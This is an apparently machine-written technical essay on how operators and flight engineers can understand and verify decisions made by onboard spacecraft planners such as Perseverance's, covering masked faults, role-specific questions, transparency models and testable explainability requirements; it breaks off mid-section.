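# Explaining autonomous spacecraft decisions to operators and flight engineers

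## How spacecraft are operated and what onboard autonomy changes

An autonomous spacecraft carries software that makes some of the decisions people on the ground would otherwise make, such as which activity to run next, when to start it, and what to do when a component fails. Nearly every spacecraft has some autonomy, because faults can occur when no antenna on Earth is receiving its signal or when a reply would arrive too late. Since the late 1990s, engineers have also flown software that plans a spacecraft's routine activities. Operators and flight engineers then have to judge from the results whether the software's decisions were sound before they send more commands. Explaining autonomous spacecraft decisions is the engineering problem of giving them the means to make that judgment.

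Operators plan and command the mission. Flight engineers are any engineers who monitor, command or maintain a spacecraft, whether from a console on Earth or as members of the crew. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divides what NASA's flight controllers do during a mission into four jobs. Monitoring means determining what state the spacecraft is in, planning means deciding what it will do and when, execution covers the next activity and its outcome, and fault management means determining whether something is wrong and what the effects are. Software can take over part of any of these jobs.

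### One conventional cycle

*Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, usually operates a deep-space probe that has no onboard planner. Scientists choose observations. Planners place them on a timeline with the engineering activities and use software to help check the plan against the flight rules, the mission's standing limits on what anyone may command. A typical flight rule might forbid pointing a camera at the Sun. Engineers then turn the plan into a sequence, which is a list of timed commands, check it against the rules again and transmit it to the spacecraft (the uplink). The spacecraft executes each command at its set time.

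How far ahead teams plan depends on the mission. For Cassini, which toured Saturn, planners fixed the trajectory ten years before the main mission, drafted the command sequence two years before it, and began the final refinement about 20 weeks before execution. The team operating the Curiosity rover on Mars plans one to three sols (Martian days) at a time.

After executing a sequence, the spacecraft downlinks data. Some of the data are telemetry channels, each a time series of one measured or software-reported value, such as battery voltage. Others are event records, which JPL calls EVRs. These are time-stamped messages from the flight software that each report one event, such as a failed command. Engineers compare both kinds of data with the predict, an outcome they simulated before commanding. Because the sequence fixes what should happen and when, they need only one predict, and a good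 model of the spacecraft makes it accurate. If the telemetry matches the predict, the engineers can be fairly confident that the sequence ran as intended. They then use their assessment of the spacecraft's health to make the next plan.

Distance slows operations and limits what engineers can see. Mars is about 225 million kilometres away on average, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, so a radio signal takes roughly twelve and a half minutes each way and nobody can steer a rover live. The link also has limited bandwidth, so the spacecraft cannot send everything it measures and engineers often work from sparse telemetry. Delay also affects crewed missions. Frank describes trials in a mock-up deep-space habitat with simulated delays of a few seconds for the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars. The mental workload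 of crew and flight controllers generally rose with the delay, and planning and fault-management software reduced it.

When a serious fault occurs and nobody can attend to it, a spacecraft traditionally enters safe mode, a minimal, stable state in which it waits for instructions. Safe mode usually protects the vehicle, but the spacecraft loses the day's planned work.

Timed sequences also waste time and energy. Planners can't know exactly how long a rover will take to warm a motor or finish a drive, so they allow extra time. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of several Curiosity campaigns in which blocks of activity finished on average more than 20 percent early. The rover then stayed awake, using energy, until the next scheduled start time. Shorter allowances would be risky because an activity that overruns can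 cancel the next one and everything that depends on it. Planners set their margins so that this happens in fewer than one plan in a hundred.

### The same cycle with an onboard planner

An onboard planner is flight software that chooses and times activities from goals, priorities and constraints. Its scheduler sets the times. The ground team sends the planner these goals, priorities and constraints, together called intent, instead of timed commands. For example, a timed sequence might start heating a camera at 10:20 and take a picture at 11:00. With intent, the team would request the picture at any time between 10:00 and 14:00, once the camera is warm and the drive is over, with the battery above 40 percent. The team would also request a film of passing dust devils if there is energy to spare.

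People still hold a good deal of control under this arrangement. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports that before the Perseverance rover's planner took over, the team told the rover's scientists that the software could shift the time of an activity, but the scientists would decide what the activity contained and when it was allowed to happen.

Operators give up knowing in advance how the day will go. Chien (2025) explains in *Trusted AI on Mars* that Perseverance's planner revises its schedule about once an hour while the rover is awake, and again when execution departs far enough from the plan. Each revision can change the rest of the day. On a warmer morning, for example, heating takes less time, so the rover takes its picture earlier and sleeps sooner, and by the afternoon the schedule may look quite different from what it would have been after a cold morning.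 Castano and colleagues point out that small changes in the spacecraft or its surroundings can lead to drastically different executions that all count as nominal, because each carries out the operators' intent.

A single prediction is therefore much less useful for judging how the spacecraft behaved. The ground team has to simulate many possible days, with different task durations, power draws and conditions, and see which of them the actual day resembled. Even a clear departure from expectations may be healthy, because the spacecraft may have swapped one task for another in response to something it observed. This was hardly possible with a timed sequence, which either ran or stopped early on a fault. To tell a healthy departure from a problem, an engineer needs to know why the planner did what it did.

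### Masked faults

Castano and colleagues also warn that autonomy can hide a weak subsystem by planning around it. With such a masked fault, operators don't notice the loss of performance because the spacecraft keeps producing sensible plans.

An invented case shows how this can happen. An orbiter runs on battery power every night, starting with a full charge of 1,000 watt-hours. Heaters and the computer use 300 watt-hours before sunrise, each observation uses 60, and a flight rule forbids the charge from dropping below 400. That leaves enough energy for five observations, and the ground team requests five, three high-priority and two low-priority.

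Then the battery starts to fail. When a full charge comes to only 940 watt-hours, the planner drops one low-priority observation. At 880 it drops both. Each of these nights still ends with 400 watt-hours in store, as it did when the battery was new. No alarm goes off, every observation that starts also finishes, and the ground team had marked the missing ones as expendable. Nobody asks what is wrong until the charge falls to 820 and the planner drops a high-priority observation. A timed sequence would have revealed the problem on the first bad night, because it would have run all five observations and left 340 watt-hours, below the limit.

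A correct explanation of any one night would not have helped much. The planner dropped the observation because energy was short, but an operator could easily read that as an ordinary busy night. To catch the fault, someone has to compare nights or watch the energy at full charge, the one quantity that replanning does not smooth out.

Perseverance's planner could mask a fault this way, since Chien lists battery performance among the things it adjusts to. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96 percent of the activities marked as optional ran successfully, so a run of dropped ones, which might indicate such a fault, ought to stand out if someone keeps count. However, Waldram reports that the ground model predicts a lower battery charge than the rover reaches, so the battery could presumably lose some capacity without its charge falling below the prediction.

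### Three kinds of decision-maker

What an engineer can ask of an explanation depends on the software that made the decision.

The simplest onboard decisions follow fixed rules. For example, the software switches off a heater if a temperature stays above a limit for five readings in a row. Much onboard fault detection, isolation (diagnosing the cause) and recovery, known as FDIR, works this way. In principle, naming the rule and showing the readings that triggered it is enough to explain the decision, though this is harder when one broken part triggers a dozen rules at once.

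Other software searches over an explicit model. Engineers specify the activities, resources and constraints, and the program looks for a plan that satisfies them. Perseverance's planner works this way, placing activities one at a time in order of priority. Diagnosis programs also search, tracing symptoms back through a model of the hardware. Frank describes one example, the Advanced Caution and Warning System, which his NASA project built to recognise about 3,500 ways the Orion crew capsule can fail. Engineers can explain the result of a search by identifying the constraint, or the more important activity, that ruled out an alternative. They can also change one item in the model and rerun the search to see whether the result changes, though the model itself may be wrong about the hardware.

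A learned planner chooses actions using a model trained on data or simulation, such as a neural network policy or a language model. Engineers can record the model's inputs and outputs, but they can't read a reason such as "not enough energy" directly from the numbers inside the network, so they have to infer it by other means.

A spacecraft may well carry more than one kind of autonomy. On Perseverance, the planner works alongside separate fault protection, autonomous driving and software that picks rocks for the instruments to examine. An engineer investigating a puzzling event may first have to find out which program was responsible.

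### Explanation, faithfulness and safety

An explanation answers a person's question about why the spacecraft made a decision by describing the inputs and the goals, rules, constraints or learned behaviour that turned them into an action. An explanation is faithful if its claims match what produced the decision, and post-hoc if a separate method constructs it after the decision.

An explanation can be convincing but unfaithful. Suppose a planner skipped a picture because the only free slot came before the camera could warm up. A program on the ground finds that the battery was also low that morning and gives that as the reason. The operators believe it, cut the next day's drive to save energy, leave the camera's slot where it was, and lose the picture again. Post-hoc explanations are open to this error because the way they are produced doesn't guarantee that they match the original decision.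 Many may be right, but someone has to check them.

Explaining a decision is also different from proving it safe. An explanation concerns one decision that the software made, whereas a safety argument has to cover the decisions it could make, including those it never will. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes work on the safety of Perseverance's planner. According to Chien, the team showed that the scheduler always terminates, tested its functions one by one, and converted plans that had already run on Mars into plans for the new software. There were too many possible executions to test them all, so the team tested a selection. This work gives good grounds for trusting the planner in general, but it would not tell an operator why a particular picture is missing. Conversely, "The rover drove at dusk because nobody had written a constraint against it" may be a faithful explanation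 of a dangerous decision.

### What is flying in 2026

Spacecraft used onboard planning long before it was introduced on Mars. Gaines and colleagues list Remote Agent, which ran on the Deep Space One probe for about 48 hours in total in 1999; the planner on the Earth Observing One satellite, which flew for more than a dozen years; and IPEX, a small satellite that used a planner for about fourteen months. Perseverance's planner was still in development when they wrote in 2022.

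The planner took over the rover's operations on 5 October 2023. Waldram describes a cautious introduction. In the first trial on Mars, the planner had control for about half an hour and ran only dummy activities; in the third, it ran real activities for a whole sol. The first operational version could stretch or shrink the timeline but kept activities in order, and a later one could reorder them and add optional ones. Several abilities have stayed switched off because their benefit did not justify the work of testing and preparing them for operations. The 2022 paper had announced two of these for later phases: activities that expand until time or energy runs out, and groups of alternatives from which the planner picks the richest that the available resources allow.

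Chien reports that the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols by 25 September 2025. In March 2025, Waldram counted 159 anomaly reports on the mission since the changeover. Of these, 25 concerned the new way of operating, and none had forced the team to abandon it. The team had gone back to the old method only around solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and for a flight software update. Chien, Francis and Gaines write in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026) that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly, and Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the gain in science productivity at more than 10 percent. Much of this record comes from the people who built and run the planner. Even so, two years of daily use on a flagship mission is strong evidence that operators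 will accept such software, although it does not show how well they understand individual decisions.

Scheduling is also moving on board satellites closer to Earth. SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026), a trade-press report, describes one company's demonstration.

Learned models have reached space in narrower roles. In December 2025 generative AI planned the routes for two of Perseverance's drives, but it ran on the ground. Verma (2026) reports in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the rover now drives itself and locates itself on the map, while the team is still exploring generative AI for steering it along longer routes. ScienceAlert's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* describes a satellite carrying a model that takes both images and text. Operators can give it a new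 target with a written prompt, a change that once required new command sequences and software. The model recognises what is in an image but does not plan the satellite's activities, and it had made only two live captures in orbit when the article was written.

The more ambitious results in fault response are older and mostly come from trials. Astronauts on the International Space Station spent seven months managing a water analyser with the help of planning and diagnosis software, and Frank reports a success rate of 88 percent for crew and software together. The Orion diagnosis system ran on a laptop, using data from the capsule's 2014 test flight. Perseverance's planner can reschedule after an activity fails, but the rover's fault protection remains a separate system. Castano and colleagues designed a set of ground tools for understanding an onboard planner, but left the tools for fault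 response to future work.

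## What each operator and engineer needs to know, and when

An explanation helps an operator only while there is still a decision to make. A team can work out which explanations a spacecraft must support by listing the decisions people will make next, the facts that would change each decision, and how long the person has to get those facts.

Suppose the power engineer for the orbiter with the failing battery tells the planning team every day how much energy to count on for the coming night. If a full charge holds less energy than before, she lowers the figure and starts an investigation, so she needs the latest measurement every day before the team meets. The scientist whose observation the planner dropped has to decide whether to request it again at the same priority. He needs to know what ran short, or what replaced his observation, before the team ranks the next night's requests.

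This approach also keeps the list short. A question can wait for a slower review if no answer to it could change what the person does next.

### The people and their decisions

JPL traces its research on operating autonomous spacecraft to an October 2017 workshop. The two main findings concerned the effect of autonomy on uplink planning and the need to gain the trust of operators and scientists. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021), Castano, Vaquero and colleagues started from NASA's plan for operating Europa Clipper, a probe to Jupiter's moon Europa, and worked out how people's jobs would change if a spacecraft did its own planning.

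Scientists choose goals and rank them. With a timed sequence, they have to cut their requests until the plan fits, but with an onboard planner they can request more than the spacecraft can do and let the lowest-ranked goals drop out. To decide how hard to argue for a higher rank, a scientist then needs to know how likely the observation is to be made at its current rank.

The mission planner oversees the whole plan and passes each problem to the team that can fix it. A missing picture could be a problem for the camera team, the power team or the scientists who ranked it, so the mission planner needs an explanation that at least shows which team should handle it.

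Subsystem engineers are responsible for one part of the spacecraft, such as power, temperature control or data storage. Castano and colleagues (2023) point out that the performance of these parts depends directly on the tasks the planner schedules. If the battery ends the day with low charge, it may be weak, or it may have powered an extra observation. To tell which, the engineer needs to know which tasks ran and how the battery behaved in simulations of similar days.

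Fault-protection engineers are responsible for the fault response. According to the 2021 study, they will ask what triggered the response, what the software diagnosed, and how it reacted. The diagnosis deserves particular attention because a response that suits it can still harm the spacecraft if the diagnosis is wrong.

The autonomy engineer, a new role, is responsible for how the autonomous software behaves across the whole spacecraft and oversees the merging of everyone's changes into the main plan. According to Castano and colleagues, early user studies indicated that the role made operations much easier. The autonomy engineer has to know both conventional operations and the onboard software, and explain the software's behaviour in terms that people who are used to timed sequences will recognise. For instance, if the planner moves a picture by two hours, the autonomy engineer can tell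 the camera team whether the new time is still inside the window they set.

Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, expect future missions to need a specialist who coordinates between scientists and the autonomy. They want the software to simplify the job so that the specialist doesn't become a single point of failure. A power engineer on a night shift should be able to find out, without waking anyone, which activities ran.

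On a crewed flight, an astronaut may have to do several of these jobs at once.

### Questions at each stage

The table gives a starting list of questions for each role. A real mission would add its own.

| Role | Before uplink | During execution, if anyone can intervene | After downlink | After an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | How likely is my observation, and whose does it displace? | Is this short-lived event worth a change of target? | Which observations ran, and what displaced the rest? | Can we still get the lost data, and at what cost to other goals? |
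| Mission planner | Which goals conflict, and which outcomes come close to a limit? | Does the rest of the plan still hold? | Did the spacecraft do what the team agreed? | Which goals or limits must change, and who will change them? |
| Subsystem engineer | How low could the battery go, or how full the memory? | Is a reading heading for its limit? | Given what ran, did my subsystem perform as modelled? | What can the subsystem still support? |
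| Fault-protection engineer | Which faults could interrupt this plan, and what would the software do? | Is the spacecraft stable? | What triggered the response, what was the diagnosis, and what did the software do? | Should the trigger, the diagnosis or the response change? |
| Autonomy engineer | Why does this goal fail in some simulations? | Is this surprising schedule within the intent? | Which inputs and constraints settled the decision, and is replanning hiding a weakness? | Does the error lie in the intent, the model or the software? |
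| Astronaut | What may the software do without asking me? | Must I act now, and what happens if I don't? | What did the software do while the crew slept? | What have we lost, and what would one more failure take? |

The time people have before uplink varies a great deal. Chan and colleagues describe how Mars rover teams plan first for the next two to three months, then for three to five sols, and finally activity by activity, often for a single sol. Scientists can discuss the aims of a campaign for weeks, but the people filling in tomorrow's plan have to finish before the day's last uplink. Castano and colleagues propose checking each change quickly against the most likely course of events and running the full set of simulations later. Some scientists in JPL's user study of its tools, however, wanted the detailed predictions sooner.

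A single percentage is often not enough to base a decision on. Suppose a picture succeeds in 95 of 100 simulated days. If the planner skips it in the other five, the team may be content. But if the planner takes the picture and leaves the battery barely above its minimum, the power engineer will want to know what those five days have in common, and which goal or constraint the team could relax to avoid draining the battery so far.

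During execution, operators need to know whether to intervene, though on many missions they can't. Operators can command some Earth satellites almost live. A Mars rover with a problem typically stops and waits. A spacecraft flying past a moon can't stop, and a radio signal from Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth, so the encounter may be over before anyone knows something went wrong. The team therefore has to agree before uplink what the software may do if, say, a camera fails halfway through.

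After downlink, people ask what happened and why, and sometimes why nothing happened. Castano and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that looks for plumes erupting from Triton, Neptune's largest moon, and reports none. There may have been no plumes, the detector's threshold may have been too high, or someone may have set the sensor's gain wrongly. A scientist would draw a conclusion about Triton in the first case but ask for a fix in the other two, so a report of "no plume" needs to include some evidence about the detector. One negative result can't show which explanation is right, but many observations can make one much more likely than another.

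People usually have longer to think about an anomaly, and they must make a more lasting decision. The cause may be the goals the team sent, the planner's model or the hardware, and each needs a different correction. For example, if a heater took longer than planned because the camera was colder than the model assumed, raising the picture's priority will not help.

### Eight cases at Neptune

Castano and colleagues invented a mission to find out which explanations a real one might need. Its spacecraft tours the Neptune system and makes several close flybys of Triton. They chose this setting because long communication delays, narrow bandwidth and brief flybys make autonomy attractive and operations difficult. They worked out eight scenarios for the mission.

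Two cases involve monitoring Neptune's magnetic surroundings. In one, the software stores detailed readings when the field is active and coarse averages when it is quiet, which leaves room for other data. In the other, it looks for moments when magnetic field lines reconnect. It saves the full data if it finds one and discards the data otherwise, so a scientist who suspects it missed an event can't check.

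Three of the cases involve mapping. In the first, the software may interrupt a map of Triton to observe a plume. In the second, it may interrupt a map of Neptune to follow a storm whose position is only roughly known. In both, it may then replan to lose as little of the map as possible. In the third, the camera resets while the spacecraft is mapping Triton.

The remaining three concern planned observations of particular targets. In one, a camera reset makes an observation run long, so the planner skips low-priority targets to protect those the mission will have only one chance to see. In another, an engine burn draws more power than expected, so the fault response interrupts a camera observation and the planner moves it to a later time. In the third, the software adjusts a camera's exposure time and the number of exposures it combines based on the noise in the images, while keeping the result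 small enough to send to Earth.

The study tabulates what operators would need in each scenario and splits some scenarios into variants, such as a plume that the detector misses, one that interrupts mapping, and one that the spacecraft can observe while mapping. The needs before uplink include analysing priorities and violated constraints, and finding out why something did or didn't work in simulation. After downlink, operators need explanations of discarded or compressed data, of detected or missed events, and of how the planner's choices relate to the team's intent, the onboard resources and the viewing geometry. They also need an estimate of the state of the spacecraft and its environment, and answers to the questions about the fault response. Because the scenarios are imagined, the list is a good prompt for a mission team but may not cover everything the team needs to consider.

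### A camera reset over Triton

When the camera resets during mapping, the onboard software detects the interruption, checks that the camera works and reschedules the remaining pictures to cover as much ground as it can. JPL's description has no figures, so these are invented. The plan calls for 40 pictures at two minutes each in an 80-minute window. The camera resets after the 18th picture, 36 minutes in, and restarting and checking it takes 12 minutes. That leaves 32 minutes, enough for 16 more pictures, so the planner drops the six that would add the least new ground. The data reach Earth on day 1. The camera's next scheduled use is on day 4, and the goals for the next flyby must be sent to the spacecraft on day 10.

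| Role | Question | Deadline | Sufficient answer | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-protection engineer | Did the software respond correctly, and is it safe to use the camera again? | Day 3, in time to cancel the next use | The reading that triggered the response, the diagnosis, and each action with its time and result | Let the next use go ahead, or command the camera to stay off |
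| Power engineer (subsystem) | Does the battery's charge fit what actually ran? | Day 4, when the planners need a starting charge | The charge, set against simulations that include a similar reset | Confirm the usual starting charge, or lower it and investigate |
| Autonomy engineer | Why did the planner drop these six pictures? | Day 5, before the scientists meet | The time left after the reset, the rule about new ground, and the area that a different six would have cost | Keep the rule, or correct the goals or the model |
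| Scientist | What ground is missing, and can the next flyby cover it? | Day 6, when the team ranks its goals | A map of the gap, and the chance of filling it at each priority | Request the missing ground, or accept the gap |
| Mission planner | What must change before the next flyby, and who will change it? | Day 8, to leave time for simulations | The others' findings, with someone responsible for each open problem | Approve the goals, or send them back |

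By day 3, the fault-protection engineer needs only enough evidence to judge whether switching the camera back on could damage it. If she can't tell, she can keep it off and lose a few pictures. None of these people needs to know by day 10 exactly why the camera reset. The cause might be a stray particle that upset its memory or a failing power supply, and finding out could take weeks.

The fault-protection engineer's deadline comes first because the scientist can't estimate the chance of filling the gap until someone has decided whether the camera will be available. Someone also has to compare this flyby with earlier ones, since repeated resets could point to a masked fault in the camera.

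### How a team arrives at its intent

If the planner drops a picture because it ranked lowest, the scientist who wanted it may ask who ranked it there and why. The answer isn't available on board. Castano and colleagues observe that missions don't currently write down how goals relate to one another, and that these relationships come out in team discussions.

Chan and colleagues studied those discussions through about ten hours of interviews with ten people who worked on the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers. Four had worked only on Curiosity and six on both missions, and seven were veterans of Mars operations. The interviews were held online, lasted 45 to 90 minutes each, and covered how people planned, negotiated and passed information between science and engineering. The researchers transcribed the interviews, coded them for recurring observations and kept a pattern only if it matched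 the experiences of more than three people.

The researchers found that scientists begin with rough ideas of what they might observe and what resources they will have. As data arrive and engineers work out what is possible, the scientists compare plans, argue, compromise and gradually become clear about what they want. The researchers think it is unrealistic to assume, as research on automated planning often does, that people can state their intent completely at the outset.

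The interviews also showed that much of the work consists of helping colleagues understand each other. Some operators bring colleagues up to date when staff rotate, some translate between scientists and engineers, and others narrow the options so that the team finishes on time. About 40 percent of the quotations that the researchers coded concerned translating between scientists and engineers. The missions created several of these coordinating roles months after operations began, once the need became obvious.

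Seven of the ten interviewees had coordinating roles, so coordination was likely to look important. The researchers relied on interviews and did not watch people work. They did the study before Perseverance's onboard planner took over and didn't measure anyone's trust in autonomous software. Their advice on earning that trust, such as analysing risks accurately and stating them clearly, is sensible but untested. The finding about intent is better supported, because it concerns work that the interviewees did regularly and agrees with what JPL's researchers say about unwritten relationships between goals.

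If intent emerges in this way, explaining a dropped picture requires both the constraint or ranking that ruled it out, which the spacecraft can supply, and the reason for the ranking, which has to come from the ground team. The team should preferably write that reason down when they agree on the ranking, since the person reading the downlink may not have been in the meeting. Without it, an engineer can confirm that the planner followed its instructions but not that the instructions matched what the scientists wanted.

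### Crews that cannot wait for Earth

At Mars's average distance, an astronaut who asks Earth a question waits about 25 minutes for the reply, even if someone answers at once. Crews will also be small. In 2019, Frank noted that Gateway, a station NASA was then planning near the Moon, would have four crew members, while the International Space Station has six or more. Frank added that a crew of four can't take over everything ground teams do.

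An astronaut lacks much of the background that a flight controller has. In the seven-month trial with the water analyser, Frank's team therefore gave the crew the software's recommendations along with hardware diagrams, short system descriptions and data displays that crews don't normally see. After a fault, a crew also needs to know how much backup is left. The Orion diagnosis system includes a program that works out which functions a fault has disabled and which have lost their backup and would fail with one more fault. A crew could use this to decide whether to carry on or return home.

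They need much less for routine work. In another demonstration, an astronaut could switch on a rack of experiments with a single action. The software then issued 59 commands and monitored 236 items of data, covering the duties of three flight controllers. After repeated trials, Frank's team concluded that simplifying such a program may mean showing some information only on request.

The crew largely ignored a feature of the water-analyser software that looked for unusual patterns in the data. Its results didn't prompt any direct action, and the team left it out of later demonstrations. A specialist on Earth with a week to investigate might have found the same results useful.

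Crews followed the software's recommendations more readily than Frank expected. The software at first relied on hardware measurements made before launch, and he warns that an error in the software would mislead the crew. Astronauts therefore need a way to notice a bad recommendation without repeating the whole analysis. For example, advice to switch to a backup pump could include the one flow reading it is based on, so that the astronaut can check the pump before switching.

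### Situation awareness, and whether more detail helps

Operators and engineers need what human factors researchers call situation awareness. In 1995 Mica Endsley described it as a person's knowledge of the state of a changing environment, and divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In the Triton case, an operator perceives that the spacecraft took 34 of 40 pictures, understands that a reset used up the time for the other six, and projects that the next flyby could capture them if the camera keeps working.

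*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) built on this to describe what an interface should tell people about an autonomous system, which it calls an agent. Level 1 of its model covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers its predictions, including the chance of success and the uncertainty.

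Endsley's levels build on each other, since nobody can understand a situation without first perceiving it, but the levels of transparency don't have to. Chen and colleagues point out that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. This would suit an astronaut with a minute to decide. An autonomy engineer reviewing yesterday's schedule will mostly want the reasoning, but the old predictions can also show her where the model needs correcting, for example if the planner predicted that the camera would warm up in 20 minutes and it took 35.

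The model is therefore useful for checking a list of questions. A team that has written down only "what happened?" and "why?" will notice that it forgot to ask what the software expected to happen. But the team still has to start from the decisions, because the model doesn't cover which facts matter to which person.

Some evidence favours giving people more information. Chen, Barnes and colleagues simulated two military systems designed around the model, one a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers and the other a planner for several uncrewed vehicles. Across the studies, people consistently performed better with more transparent agents and considered them more trustworthy. However, the researchers were testing their own model, and their participants supervised simulated military agents, whereas a flight engineer may be reconstructing yesterday's events from sparse telemetry.

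Greater trust isn't necessarily an improvement either. Chen and colleagues had argued that people who learn more about an unreliable system should trust it less. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting the system's decisions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Their analysis also includes the possibility that someone may correctly notice that the system is wrong and then make the wrong correction, so an engineer who sees that a schedule is bad still needs to know enough to send a better one.

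More information also takes longer to read and, according to the 2014 report, is likely to increase the operator's workload, although good graphics and ready-made calculations can offset part of the increase. People also differ in what they want to be told. One rover operator interviewed by Chan and colleagues gave some coworkers just the facts, because they liked to decide for themselves, and told others, "I think that this is the right thing to do".

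The simulations and the neglected anomaly detector both suggest that more detail is most likely to help when it bears on the decision and the person has time to use it. A sensible display would show each role the short answer first and let people open the rest if they need it. This is easy when the details are already on the astronaut's own computer. When the spacecraft is at Neptune, operators wait about eight hours for a reply to a request for more detail, and the extra data take up downlink capacity that science could use, so the team has to decide in advance which details the spacecraft will send automatically.

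## Writing explanation requirements that can be tested

When a space agency buys a spacecraft, it gives the supplier a list of requirements, and someone has to show before launch that the spacecraft meets each one. The questions that operators and engineers need answered therefore have to be written as requirements that can be tested. "The system shall be explainable" can't be tested because it doesn't define what counts as an explanation. Suppose that during a demonstration the software rejects a request for a picture and displays "Not scheduled: resource conflict". The supplier might call that an explanation, while the scientist who requested the picture might disagree because the message doesn't show whether the spacecraft lacked energy, memory or time.

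Borrowing a definition of explainability doesn't help much in writing a testable requirement. *Machine learning handbook* (2024) is guidance from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry write common standards. It describes explainability as the extent to which people can come to understand a model's behaviour, but this definition doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. The handbook also lists explainability among the main challenges of machine learning, partly because researchers have yet to establish what explanations are for and what properties they need.

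### What a testable requirement names

A testable requirement names seven things:

- the class of decision. "All autonomous decisions" would include every adjustment of a heater, so a requirement might cover only the observations that the planner rejects.
- the person who needs the answer. A power engineer can use a graph of battery current that would mean little to a geologist.
- the question. "Why did the planner reject my picture?" and "Will it fit tomorrow?" need different evidence.
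- the time allowed, and the event that starts the clock. "Within two hours" could mean two hours after the decision, after the data reach Earth, or after somebody asks.
- the evidence supplied, such as the constraint that ruled the picture out and the battery charge that the planner assumed.
- the standard of faithfulness, meaning what has to match the original decision and how closely.
- the verification method, with its pass mark.

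Without a requirement that explanations be faithful, a supplier could pass with explanations that are prompt and clear but wrong. For example, ground software that attributed a missing picture to a low battery, when the camera was actually too cold, could still meet all the other requirements.

The pass mark determines how many cases the team has to test. Suppose a tool correctly explains 59 randomly chosen decisions in a row. A tool with a 5 percent error rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of doing this, since 0.95^59 is about 0.048. The team can therefore be 95 percent confident that the tool's error rate is below 5 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, they need 299 correct explanations in a row. Three hand-picked examples at a design review establish very little, and even 299 cases help only if they resemble the decisions the spacecraft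 will make in flight.

### What existing documents demand

The European standard closest to the subject is ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), which covers how well people on the ground can operate an uncrewed spacecraft. It replaced a 2008 edition in October 2025. Each mission tailors the standard by selecting the requirements that apply to it and adding its own, and the contract makes the result binding on the supplier. According to ESA's slides *Operability in the SAVOIR context*, ESA puts tailored operability requirements into its invitations to tender. Engineers may still meet the 2008 text in older contracts, since it also became a European Standard, EN 16603-70-11, which SIST (2015), the Slovenian standards body, published.

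The ECSS standard mostly requires that the ground be able to see the spacecraft's internal status, configuration and performance, at a level of detail and with delays that the mission specifies. This includes what engineers need for later diagnosis. When the software follows fixed rules, the detailed clauses come close to requiring an explanation. The ground must be able to obtain any parameter an autonomous function uses, including its inputs and outputs. The spacecraft must be able to report the definition of every onboard monitor, including the quantity it checks and the threshold. An anomaly report must identify the anomaly and give its time and the input data. Together these supply the rule and the readings that triggered it. Another clause specifies that a single detected failure should trigger a single monitor. If designers can achieve this, engineers won't have to deal with a dozen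 rules firing at once.

Some clauses require the spacecraft to report a cause. When it reconfigures itself, telemetry must indicate why by the time the process ends. When it enters safe mode, the reason must be available in both real-time telemetry and onboard storage. According to a note, engineers reconstruct the cause from the event reports before and after the failure, so ECSS seems to expect people to work out part of the explanation.

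The demands on a planner are much weaker. ECSS defines four levels of autonomy for routine operations, from E1, where the ground mainly controls the spacecraft in real time, to E4, where the spacecraft replans to meet goals. It refers to detailed requirements for stored commands, onboard procedures and actions triggered by events, but to none for goal-based replanning. The spacecraft must also report autonomous actions "of operational significance", which a note defines as those that change the onboard configuration or require the ground to intervene. A planner's decision not to take a picture may do neither, so the spacecraft may not have to report it. Engineers could obtain the planner's inputs under the general clause on parameters, but nobody would have to use them to answer the scientist's question.

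Ground operators must also be able to switch each autonomous function on or off. This lets them override the software, but they still have to know when to do so, as does a crew. NASA addresses crewed vehicles separately, in its human-rating requirements (NPR 8705.2) and its human factors standard (NASA-STD-3001, Volume 2).

The machine learning handbook is non-binding guidance for European projects, and it excludes the most critical class of software, on which lives depend. ECSS advises developers to favour explainable models when possible and to start with the simplest model that could do the job. It warns that each explanation method gives only a partial understanding of a model, and accepts that some applications gain nothing from explainability. The handbook concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning, so it is less helpful for a planner that learned by trial and error in simulation.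 Firmer rules may follow, as ECSS (2025) lists a standard for machine learning software in its October 2025 chart of documents. An ESA project on verifying machine learning also aims to contribute to an industry-wide standard, but its three test cases (detecting anomalies in telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth) do not include planning.

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which separates explanation for developers from explanation for users. The developer of a landing system may want to know why a network mistakes shadows for craters across thousands of images, and can take weeks to find out, while an operator wants to know whether to trust today's map. A spacecraft team would benefit from writing separate requirements for the two kinds of explanation. The second issue extends the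 guidance from software that assists people to software that works alongside them, but a planner that runs for days without contact is closer to the next level, where the machine has more autonomy.

ISO/IEC (2025) published a cross-industry technical specification on methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, from academics to end users. It could help a team choose a method, but the team still has to decide who on the mission needs which answer, and by when.

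### One vague requirement, rewritten three times

Explanation deadlines would suit the ECSS convention for values that depend on the mission, such as the longest delay before a spacecraft in safe mode starts transmitting. The standard has a named placeholder for each such value, and each mission supplies the number. The requirements below replace the sentence "The spacecraft shall explain its autonomous decisions" for an imaginary orbiter, using invented time limits, counts and pass marks.

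For a rejected observation:

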